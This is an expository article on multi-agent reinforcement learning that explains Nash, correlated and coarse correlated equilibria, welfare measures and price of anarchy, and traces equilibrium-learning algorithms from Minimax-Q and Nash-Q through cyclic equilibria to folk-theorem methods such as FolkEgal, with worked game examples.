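# Learning approximate Nash equilibria with high social welfare in multi-agent reinforcement learning

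## Games played over time, equilibrium and total welfare

Learning Nash equilibria with high social welfare is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own reward. In a Nash equilibrium, a concept John Nash introduced in 1950, no agent can increase its reward by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Social welfare is the sum of all the agents' rewards. A game often has many equilibria with very different social welfare, so an algorithm designed only to find an equilibrium may find one that gives every agent less reward than another equilibrium would.

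The designer wants high total welfare, but the agents will abandon any plan that leaves them worse off. This problem arises when cars meet at a junction or radios share a band of spectrum.

### Markov games

The usual model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name stochastic game. At each time step the game is in some state $s$, and the agents simultaneously choose actions, with each agent $i$ picking $a_i$ from its own finite set. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine each agent's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with a road junction, where the state records the positions of four cars and each car either moves forward or waits at each step.

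A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps everything that has happened so far to a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. Jothimurugan and colleagues need the general form because their agents respond to what others did several steps earlier. The agents' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$.

The return of agent $i$ is the reward it can expect over the whole of play. If play stops after a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon, the return is

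$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

If play never stops, the sum needs a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, to keep it finite:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma \, r_i(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 \, r_i(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth of the same reward now. Some papers score agents differently. In the junction example, $J_i$ is the probability that car $i$ completes a task its user specified, such as crossing before a certain other car.

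A one-shot game, also called a normal-form game, is a Markov game with one state and one step. In principle, one can turn any Markov game into a one-shot game by treating each complete policy as a single action, but the resulting game is enormous. For example, *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) simulates games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent. Each agent has $3^3 = 27$ deterministic stationary policies, so there are $27^3 = 19{,}683$ joint policies. With ten states, there would be more than 200 trillion.

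"Learning" means that the agents, or the algorithm that trains them, do not know $P$ in advance and must use sampled play, either to estimate $P$ or to learn without it. How much they can observe varies between papers. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited. In the setting of Kiremitci and colleagues, an agent sees only the state, its own actions and rewards, and one bit from each other agent.

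### Equilibrium within a tolerance

Write $(\pi_{-i}, \pi_i')$ for the joint policy in which agent $i$ has switched to $\pi_i'$ and nobody else has moved. A joint policy $\pi$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi_{-i}, \pi_i') - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

Setting ε to zero gives an exact Nash equilibrium. The tolerance applies to the return over the whole game, so if an agent could gain 0.01 at each of a hundred steps, its total gain would exceed a tolerance of 0.5.

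Testing whether a joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium is much easier than finding a good joint policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, they become part of agent $i$'s environment, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning can solve. The joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, the best policy for this problem earns at most ε more than $\pi_i$ does.

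Learning algorithms allow a tolerance ε because they estimate returns from samples and cannot certify exact equality. But an ε-Nash equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. Suppose the row agent chooses Top or Bottom and the column agent chooses Left or Right. Top/Left gives each agent 50, and Top/Right gives each 0. Bottom always gives the row agent 1, and it gives the column agent 1.1 on Left and 1 on Right. The only exact equilibrium is Top/Left, with a total welfare of 100. Bottom/Right has a total welfare of only 2, but it is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.1 because the row agent would lose by switching and the column agent would gain just 0.1.

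Definitions also differ in the starting states from which they check whether an agent can gain by deviating. Jothimurugan and colleagues and Kiremitci and colleagues compare returns from the initial state. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) requires that no agent can gain by deviating, whichever state play starts from. For policies that depend only on the current state, this is a Markov perfect equilibrium. This condition is stronger because it also rules out poor choices in states that play never reaches.

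Researchers call this setting non-cooperative because each agent pursues its own return and nothing binds it to a plan it would rather leave. The agents need not be hostile, and their interests may even coincide at the best outcome. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward, so the joint policy with the highest reward is automatically an equilibrium and the equilibrium condition matters little.

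With these pieces the central problem is a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi} \; W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ being an } \varepsilon\text{-Nash equilibrium.}$$

Jothimurugan and colleagues measure welfare by the average instead of the sum, which doesn't change how joint policies rank. Kiremitci and colleagues call a solution an optimal equilibrium and let each agent have its own tolerance $\varepsilon^i$. An agent with zero tolerance is fully non-cooperative. As the tolerance grows without limit, the constraint disappears and the agent will accept any joint policy that raises the total.

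### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two one-shot games show most of what can go wrong. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first, then the column agent's.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
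| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag/Stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to Hare gets 3 instead of 4. Hare/Hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to Stag gets 0 instead of 3. There is a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter plays Stag with probability $3/4$. If the other hunter plays Stag with probability $p$, Stag earns $4p$ on average and Hare always earns 3. These are equal at $p = 3/4$, so neither hunter can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 3. Welfare is 8 for Stag/Stag and 6 for each of the other two equilibria.

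Few papers focus on the mixed equilibrium. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) leaves it out of the analysis as extremely unstable. Once a hunter believes its partner is slightly more likely than 3/4 to play Stag, Stag is strictly better, and learning pushes both hunters towards a pure equilibrium. The threshold still matters because it separates the beliefs that lead to Stag/Stag from those that lead to Hare/Hare. Against a partner who plays each action half the time, Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 3, so Hare/Hare is risk-dominant by the test in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. Stag/Stag is payoff-dominant because it gives both hunters a higher payoff than Hare/Hare.

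The payoffs vary from paper to paper. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022), a hare hunter gets 3 only if the other player hunts stag, and both get 2 if both hunt hare, which moves the threshold to 2/3. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* uses the table above with every payoff divided by four. This rescaling does not change the exact equilibria, but it makes a given ε four times as large relative to the payoffs, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without the range of the rewards.

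In the prisoner's dilemma each agent either cooperates or defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Defect** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Mutual cooperation has the highest welfare, 1.0, but it is not an equilibrium, since either agent can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by defecting. Defecting is also better against a defector (0.2 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with welfare 0.4. In the stag hunt, the agents only have to reach the best outcome, which is already an equilibrium, but here there is no better equilibrium to reach. Repeating the game changes this, since agents that remember the past can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection.

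The same table shows how the tolerance ε affects the best welfare available at equilibrium. If agents choose deterministically, mutual defection is the only ε-Nash equilibrium while ε is below 0.2. From 0.2 upwards, the lopsided outcomes also qualify, because the exploited cooperator would gain only 0.2 by defecting. The best available welfare then doubles to 0.8, but one agent gets all of it and the other gets nothing. From 0.3 upwards, mutual cooperation also qualifies, with welfare 1.0. A designer who gives agents different tolerances should expect the more tolerant ones to lose out when welfare rises through lopsided outcomes.

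### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring a system of self-interested agents by the ratio between its worst Nash equilibrium and the best outcome that anyone could impose. By the time Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) republished the paper in a journal, the ratio had a name, the price of anarchy. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst. For games with rewards,

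$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\min_{\pi \in \text{NE}} W(\pi)}{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}, \qquad \text{PoS} = \frac{\max_{\pi \in \text{NE}} W(\pi)}{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)},$$

where NE is the set of exact Nash equilibria. Both lie between 0 and 1 when rewards are positive, and higher is better. Where a paper counts costs such as travel time, the same ratios come out at 1 or above and lower is better.

In the stag hunt the price of anarchy is 6/8 = 0.75 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 0.4. The difference between the two ratios is the largest share of optimal welfare that equilibrium selection can gain. The difference between the price of stability and 1 is the share that no selection rule can recover without changing the game or tolerating some incentive to deviate. Both ratios can change when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to every entry of the stag hunt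 leaves the agents facing the same choices but raises the price of anarchy to 26/28, about 0.93.

Roughgarden (2015) pointed out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that a bound on the quality of equilibria is informative only if the participants reach one. This more basic limitation applies directly to learning, where agents may cycle or stop before reaching any equilibrium.

### Welfare, Pareto optimality and fairness

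Many papers describe their target as a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which is not necessarily the equilibrium with the highest welfare. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Any joint policy that maximises total welfare is Pareto-optimal, since an improvement for one agent at nobody's expense would raise the total, but the converse is false. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal: mutual cooperation, with welfare 1.0, and the two outcomes where only one player defects, with welfare 0.8 each. The equilibrium, mutual defection, is the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

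The literature uses the term "Pareto optimality" loosely. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025) maximise a weighted sum of payoffs in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, which is a stronger property than the one in their title. Maisonhaute and colleagues list Pareto optimality as a type of equilibrium and describe three "Pareto equilibria" in the prisoner's dilemma, although an agent can profitably deviate from each of them. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) defines a "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium" as one that no other equilibrium dominates. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets that definition because it is the only equilibrium.

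The distinction between a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and one with the highest total welfare doesn't matter in the no-conflict games that Christianos and colleagues study. In these games, such as the stag hunt, the joint policies that are best for one agent are best for all of them. The Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives every agent its maximum and therefore also gives the highest sum. Results from no-conflict games are weak evidence about games where one agent's best equilibrium is another's worst.

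A sum is also indifferent to who gets what, and some authors prefer other measures. The most common alternative multiplies the agents' returns, and another looks only at the worst-off agent. Maisonhaute and colleagues compare an outcome that pays 10 and 1 with one that pays 3 to each:

| Returns | Sum | Product | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

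The product penalises inequality, but here not by enough to reverse the ranking, while the worst-off measure does reverse it. Kiremitci and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, cover the sum and the product with one formula,

$$SW(\pi) = \sum_i w^i g^i(J_i(\pi)),$$

in which $w^i$ is a positive weight and $g^i$ is an increasing function. Taking $g^i(x) = x$ with equal weights gives the sum. Taking the logarithm gives the product, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying what is inside them, and this requires every return to be positive.

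### Correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann defined in 1974, allows a mediator to draw a joint action from a known distribution $\mu$ and tell each agent privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying, even after using its recommendation to guess what the others were told. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) writes the approximate version as

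$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[u_i(\phi_i(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\right] \le \delta,$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $\phi_i$ is any rule that replaces recommended actions with others. A traffic light is the standard picture: a driver who sees green infers that the crossing traffic sees red, and has no wish to stop.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each agent decides before hearing its recommendation whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action, and no agent gains by committing. In the formula, this restricts $\phi_i$ to constant functions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, so each broader concept can raise the best achievable welfare. It doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does,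 so no distribution that includes cooperation is a CCE.

For games with states, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) calls a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) perfect if no agent gains by deviating, whichever state play starts from, and non-perfect if this holds only for the distribution of starting states.

### NP-hard and PPAD-hard

Finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard, even in one-shot games between two agents. This means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which here is the size of the game. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

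Deciding whether an equilibrium exists can also be hard. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite a proof that this is NP-complete (NP-hard, with answers that are quick to check) when each agent's goal is to reach certain states, even if transitions are not random.

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general one-shot game is PPAD-hard, even though an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. Nash proved that every one-shot game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. Without randomising they may have none, as in rock-paper-scissors. PPAD is a class of search problems in which an argument about paths guarantees a solution. One such problem is to find where a route ends in a network of one-way streets that is too large to draw. Every corner has at most one street in and one street out, and the route starts at a given corner with a street out and none in. The route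 must end somewhere, but following it may take an astronomical number of steps, and nobody knows an efficient shortcut that works for every such network. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class.

One-shot games are a special case of Markov games, so computing Nash equilibria is at least as hard in Markov games. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason so much recent work computes coarse correlated equilibria instead. Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear objective under linear constraints, has long been an efficient way to compute these equilibria for a one-shot game written out as a payoff table.

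## The first algorithms for learning an equilibrium, 1994 to 2008

The earliest learning algorithms for Markov games treat each state as a small one-shot game whose payoffs include expected future rewards. They solve the game at each state and use the solution to update the payoffs at the states that lead to that one. By 2003, one of these algorithms chose the equilibrium with the highest total welfare. Other algorithms, from 2001 onwards, give agents memory and sustain a good joint policy by threatening to punish any agent that deviates from it.

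### Minimax-Q

These algorithms build on Q-learning, a method for a single agent that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just observed:

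$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The agent doesn't need to know $P$, because likely next states appear more often in its updates. The entries converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. But the maximum in $V$ assumes that the agent controls what happens next, which is false when another agent also acts.

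Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), adapted the method to two-agent zero-sum games, in which one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's. The table now has an entry $Q(s,a,o)$ for each pair of an own action $a$ and an opponent's action $o$. The value of a state is the most that the agent can guarantee itself against the worst opponent:

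$$V(s) = \max_{p} \min_{o} \sum_a p(a)\, Q(s,a,o),$$

where $p$ ranges over probability distributions on the agent's actions. Linear programming finds the best $p$, and the rest of the update stays the same. Littman called the algorithm minimax-Q.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer with two players on a four-by-five grid. A player who tries to move into the other's square while holding the ball loses it, so a good defender can block a predictable attacker forever. After a million steps of training, Littman froze each learned policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The policies from ordinary Q-learning lost every completed game, while two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of theirs. A converged policy would have won about half, so a million steps were not enough for minimax-Q to converge even on this small grid.

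Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári, as he recalled in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. He also wrote there that R-Max, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, has much better guarantees. R-Max builds a model of the game and assigns the maximum reward to rarely visited states, which draws the agent towards them. The number of steps on which it acts badly grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

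Zero-sum games have no equilibrium selection problem. Total welfare is always zero, and every equilibrium gives an agent the same return, so $V(s)$ has one correct value. In other games, the one-shot game at a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and an algorithm has to pick one before it can update its value estimates.

### Nash-Q, friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

For games that are not zero-sum, each agent $i$ needs its own table $Q_i(s,a)$, where $a$ is now the joint action. The update has the same form as before:

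$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\,].$$

The algorithms differ in how they define $V_i$:

| Algorithm | Value of state $s$ to agent $i$ |
|---|---|
| Nash-Q | Agent $i$'s payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $Q_1(s,\cdot), \dots, Q_n(s,\cdot)$ |
| Friend-Q | $\max_a Q_i(s,a)$ |
| Foe-Q | $\max_{p_i} \min_{a_{-i}} \sum_{a_i} p_i(a_i)\, Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ |
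| Correlated-Q | $\sum_a \mu_s(a)\, Q_i(s,a)$, where $\mu_s$ is a correlated equilibrium of the same one-shot game |

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gave the most direct generalisation of Q-learning to these games. An agent using Nash-Q keeps a Q-table for every agent, so it must observe the others' actions and rewards as well as its own. It must also compute a Nash equilibrium at every update, which is PPAD-hard in general.

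The convergence proof for Nash-Q needs a strong condition on the one-shot games that arise during learning. Either all of them must have a global optimum, an outcome that gives every agent its highest payoff, or all of them must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no agent loses if the others depart from it. The agents must also always use an equilibrium of that kind in their updates. The stag hunt has a global optimum in Stag/Stag. The prisoner's dilemma has a saddle point in mutual defection, since a defector does better if the other agent switches to cooperating. A game in which two drivers each want the other to give way, and both want to avoid a crash, has neither. Because the condition applies to estimates that change at every step, nobody can check it in advance.

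Hu and Wellman found that the condition is stricter than necessary. They ran Nash-Q on two grid games that violate it. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three, where the agents had to select one.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced friend-or-foe Q, which avoids computing a Nash equilibrium. Each agent labels the others in advance as friends, which it assumes will help it get its best outcome, or as foes, which it assumes will minimize its payoff. In the stag hunt, a friend-Q agent plays Stag because its highest possible payoff, 4, comes from both agents playing Stag. A foe-Q agent plays Hare because Hare guarantees 3 and Stag guarantees nothing. The labels therefore determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Friend-Q can still fail among agents with the same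 interests, because when two joint actions tie for best, each agent may aim for a different one.

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced correlated-Q in 2003. A linear program that computes a correlated equilibrium can optimise a linear objective at the same time, and Greenwald and Hall's variants differ in that objective. The utilitarian variant picks

$$\mu_s \in \arg\max_{\mu} \sum_i \sum_a \mu(a)\, Q_i(s,a),$$

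where $\mu$ ranges over the correlated equilibria of the one-shot game at $s$. Another variant maximises the payoff of the worst-off agent, and a third that of the best-off agent. In a game with a single state and a single step, the utilitarian variant does exactly what a welfare-minded designer wants, at low computational cost. With more states it can go badly wrong.

### Why picking the best equilibrium at each state can lower welfare

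In an example game with two states and no discounting, agent 1 first chooses either L, which ends the game with payoffs (2, 10), or R, which leads to a coordination game. There, both agents simultaneously choose A or B. The payoffs are (3, 3) if both choose A, (1, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if their choices differ.

A state-by-state method solves the second state before the first, because the value of R depends on the outcome in the second state. The utilitarian rule selects (3, 3) in that state. Agent 1 then chooses R, which gives it 3, over L, which gives it 2.

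| Equilibrium selected in the coordination game | Agent 1's choice at the start | Final payoffs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | R | (3, 3) | 6 |
| (1, 1) | L | (2, 10) | 12 |

Choosing the worse equilibrium at the second state doubles total welfare because it discourages agent 1 from choosing R. The utilitarian rule's loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, if L gave agent 2 a reward of 1,000 instead of 10, the rule would still produce a total welfare of 6.

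This failure may surprise readers who know single-agent planning, which rests on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: from any point on, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates this principle with subgame perfection, the requirement that a joint policy remain an equilibrium after every possible history of play. Both rows of the table satisfy this requirement, but it concerns only each agent's own return against fixed policies for the others. The principle does not extend to total welfare, because the agents choosing the actions are not maximising it, and the best equilibrium of the whole game can contain a poor equilibrium of a part. If all agents share one reward, this conflict disappears and state-by-state selection is safe.

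An algorithm could avoid the problem by keeping every equilibrium payoff at each state, instead of just one, until it knows what the earlier states require, but these sets of payoffs can become very large.

### Games where the updates never settle

Even with the selection rule fixed, the updates may not converge to an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) with a simple game in which only one agent has a choice at a time. Agent 1 moves in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2. Each can keep the move or pass it to the other agent. The discount factor is 3/4.

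| State | Choice | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent 1 moves) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (agent 1 moves) | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 moves) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 moves) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No deterministic stationary joint policy is an equilibrium. If agent 2 always keeps, agent 1 gets 9 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends. If agent 1 always sends, agent 2 gets about 5.1 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends too. Agent 1 then gets nothing by sending and prefers to keep. Once agent 1 keeps, agent 2 also prefers to keep, and the cycle repeats. In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12.

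Zinkevich and colleagues studied value iteration, which applies the same updates as these learning algorithms but with $P$ known. When one agent moves at a time, Nash-Q and every variant of correlated-Q reduce to the same rule: the agent whose turn it is takes its own best action. Starting from values of zero, value iteration follows the circle above. Both agents keep in the first round, agent 1 sends in the second, both send in the third, only agent 2 sends in the fourth, and both keep again in the fifth.

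More learning would not help, because the Q-values do not determine the equilibrium probabilities. At the random equilibrium, agent 1's Q-values for keep and send both equal 4, so agent 1 is indifferent between them, but the probability 2/3 is the one that makes agent 2 indifferent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values and a different equilibrium. They noted that storing state values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem, though no algorithm they knew of did so.

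Zinkevich and colleagues proposed accepting the cycle as a solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the agents rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies, and no agent can gain by departing from the rotation at any stage. They proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds one in every game of this type. They also tested random games in which both agents move at once. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions each, all eight selection rules they tested failed to reach a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99% of games of that size. The experiments measured convergence but not the welfare of the cycles.

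Later research has mostly narrowed the class of games. Arslan and Yüksel's decentralised Q-learning (2017) treats each deterministic stationary policy as one action in a very large one-shot game. It converges if the game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from any joint policy some sequence of single-agent best responses ends at an equilibrium. The keep-or-send game is not weakly acyclic. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) covers only the two classes in its title. In both classes, some equilibrium always reaches the highest possible total welfare. Kiremitci and colleagues describe welfare as largely separate from the questions studied in this literature.

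These methods also may not model learning at all. The 2021 review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* classes most of them as ways to compute equilibria, because they require more coordination and computation than self-interested agents would naturally undertake.

### Punishment and the folk theorem

Agents that remember the past can do much better in the keep-or-send game. In one Nash equilibrium starting from state 1, agent 1 sends, agent 2 then keeps forever, and agent 1 would keep forever if agent 2 ever sent. Agent 2 keeps in state 2 because it gets 4 by keeping and nothing by sending. Agent 1 gets 9 by sending and only 4 by keeping. The returns are 9 and 6, a total of 15, compared with 4 and about 5.3, a total of about 9.3, in the stationary equilibrium.

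The general result behind this is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally long before anyone published it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it for agents who repeat a one-shot game forever and care about their average payoff. Let

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

be the lowest payoff to which the other agents can hold agent $i$ when it responds as well as it can. A list of payoffs, one per agent, is enforceable if every agent gets at least $v_i$. It is feasible if it is a weighted average of the outcomes in the payoff table, with rational weights. The theorem has two parts: every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has enforceable average payoffs, and every feasible and enforceable list is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium.

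The first part holds because an agent can always get at least $v_i$ by responding well to whatever the others do. The second part holds because the agents can rotate through outcomes in the right proportions and, if one deviates, hold it to $v_i$ for the rest of play. The deviator's one-time gain is bounded, so it does not affect an infinite average, and afterwards the deviator gets no more than it would have by complying.

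With discounting, an early gain no longer vanishes, so the agents must be patient enough for the threat to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation pays each agent 0.5 per round, defecting against a cooperator pays 0.8, and mutual defection pays 0.2. Suppose each agent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. An agent that complies gets $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. One that defects gets 0.8 now and 0.2 in every later round. Complying is at least as good if

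$$\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 0.8 + \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to $0.5 \ge 0.8 - 0.6\gamma$, or $\gamma \ge 0.5$. An agent exactly at the threshold values the next round half as much as the present one.

A known last round changes the exact result. Both agents defect in the final round, since no later round remains in which to punish them. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. An ε-Nash equilibrium is more forgiving. Under the same threat, the best deviation over $H$ rounds is to defect only in the last one, which gains 0.3. Defecting one round earlier gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3, because the other agent's punishment cuts the final payoff from 0.5 to 0.2. If agents score themselves by their average payoff, the largest gain is therefore $0.3/H$, and cooperation is an ε-equilibrium once

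$$H \ge \frac{0.3}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.01, that means 30 rounds. The averaging is essential because if agents add up their payoffs instead, the gain stays at 0.3 however long the game lasts.

When this game is repeated forever and the agents are patient, the price of stability rises from 0.4 to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 0.4 because permanent defection is still an equilibrium. Repetition thus makes the selection problem larger, since it adds better equilibria and many mediocre ones, and the folk theorem does not determine which of them learning agents will reach.

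### Algorithms that compute the threats

The proof of the folk theorem comes close to being an algorithm, and *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns it into an efficient one for two agents and average payoffs. Finding how far one agent can push down the other's payoff means solving a zero-sum game, which linear programming does quickly. The algorithm solves one such game per agent, then looks for a combination of outcomes that gives both agents more than they can guarantee themselves. It enforces that combination by threatening to push down the payoff of an agent that deviates. The resulting policies need only a small amount of memory. No efficient algorithm is known for finding an equilibrium of a general one-shot game between two agents, so this problem is easier when the game is repeated.

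*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the idea to games with states. Each round is a complete Markov game that begins at the same state and continues after every step with probability γ. Agents try to maximize their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. The paper's algorithm, FolkEgal, solves a series of single-agent problems instead of writing the game out as an enormous payoff table.

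FolkEgal first solves two zero-sum Markov games, one for each agent. The solutions give the agents' security values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and for each value a defensive policy that guarantees it and an attacking policy that holds the opponent to it. FolkEgal then looks for the joint policy that maximises the smaller of the two advantages, $J_1 - v_1$ and $J_2 - v_2$.

FolkEgal searches for that policy geometrically, treating each achievable pair of average payoffs as a point in the plane. These points fill a convex region because agents can alternate between joint policies from round to round. FolkEgal first finds the point that is best for agent 1 and the one that is best for agent 2. If they lie on opposite sides of the line where the two advantages are equal, it chooses a weight $w$ at which both points have the same value of $wJ_1 + (1-w)J_2$. It then maximises that weighted sum as a single-agent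 problem, treating the two agents as one. The solution replaces whichever of the two earlier points lies on its side of the line, and the process repeats.

Each repetition at least halves the area of the triangle that could still contain a better point. If the initial area is $\nu_0$, the error falls below ε after $\log_2(2\nu_0/\varepsilon^2)$ repetitions. For an initial area of 10,000 and a tolerance ε of 1, fifteen repetitions are enough. The agents then alternate between the last two joint policies in the right proportion, under threat of attack. If no outcome gives both agents an advantage greater than ε, they play their defensive policies instead.

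Munoz de Cote and Littman compared FolkEgal with correlated-equilibrium value iteration on five small grid games. They tried several selection rules for the correlated method, including the utilitarian one, and all gave the same results. Each entry below gives the two agents' average payoffs.

| Grid game | Correlated equilibrium at each state | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
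| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma grid, the agents can race for a shared goal in the centre or walk one step further to private goals at the sides. Racing is better for each agent whatever the other does, and the correlated method has them race. FolkEgal found a plan its designers had not expected, in which one agent walks to the shared goal and waits beside it until the other is about to reach its private goal, and they swap roles each round. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the correlated method, because much of the gap comes from repetition. FolkEgal can punish in later rounds, while the correlated method has to make every step worthwhile within a single round.

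Friend-style value iteration can do very badly when the label is wrong. In the compromise game, neither agent can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Each expects the other to do so, and they push against each other until the round ends. Both get −20, the total penalty for moving at every step.

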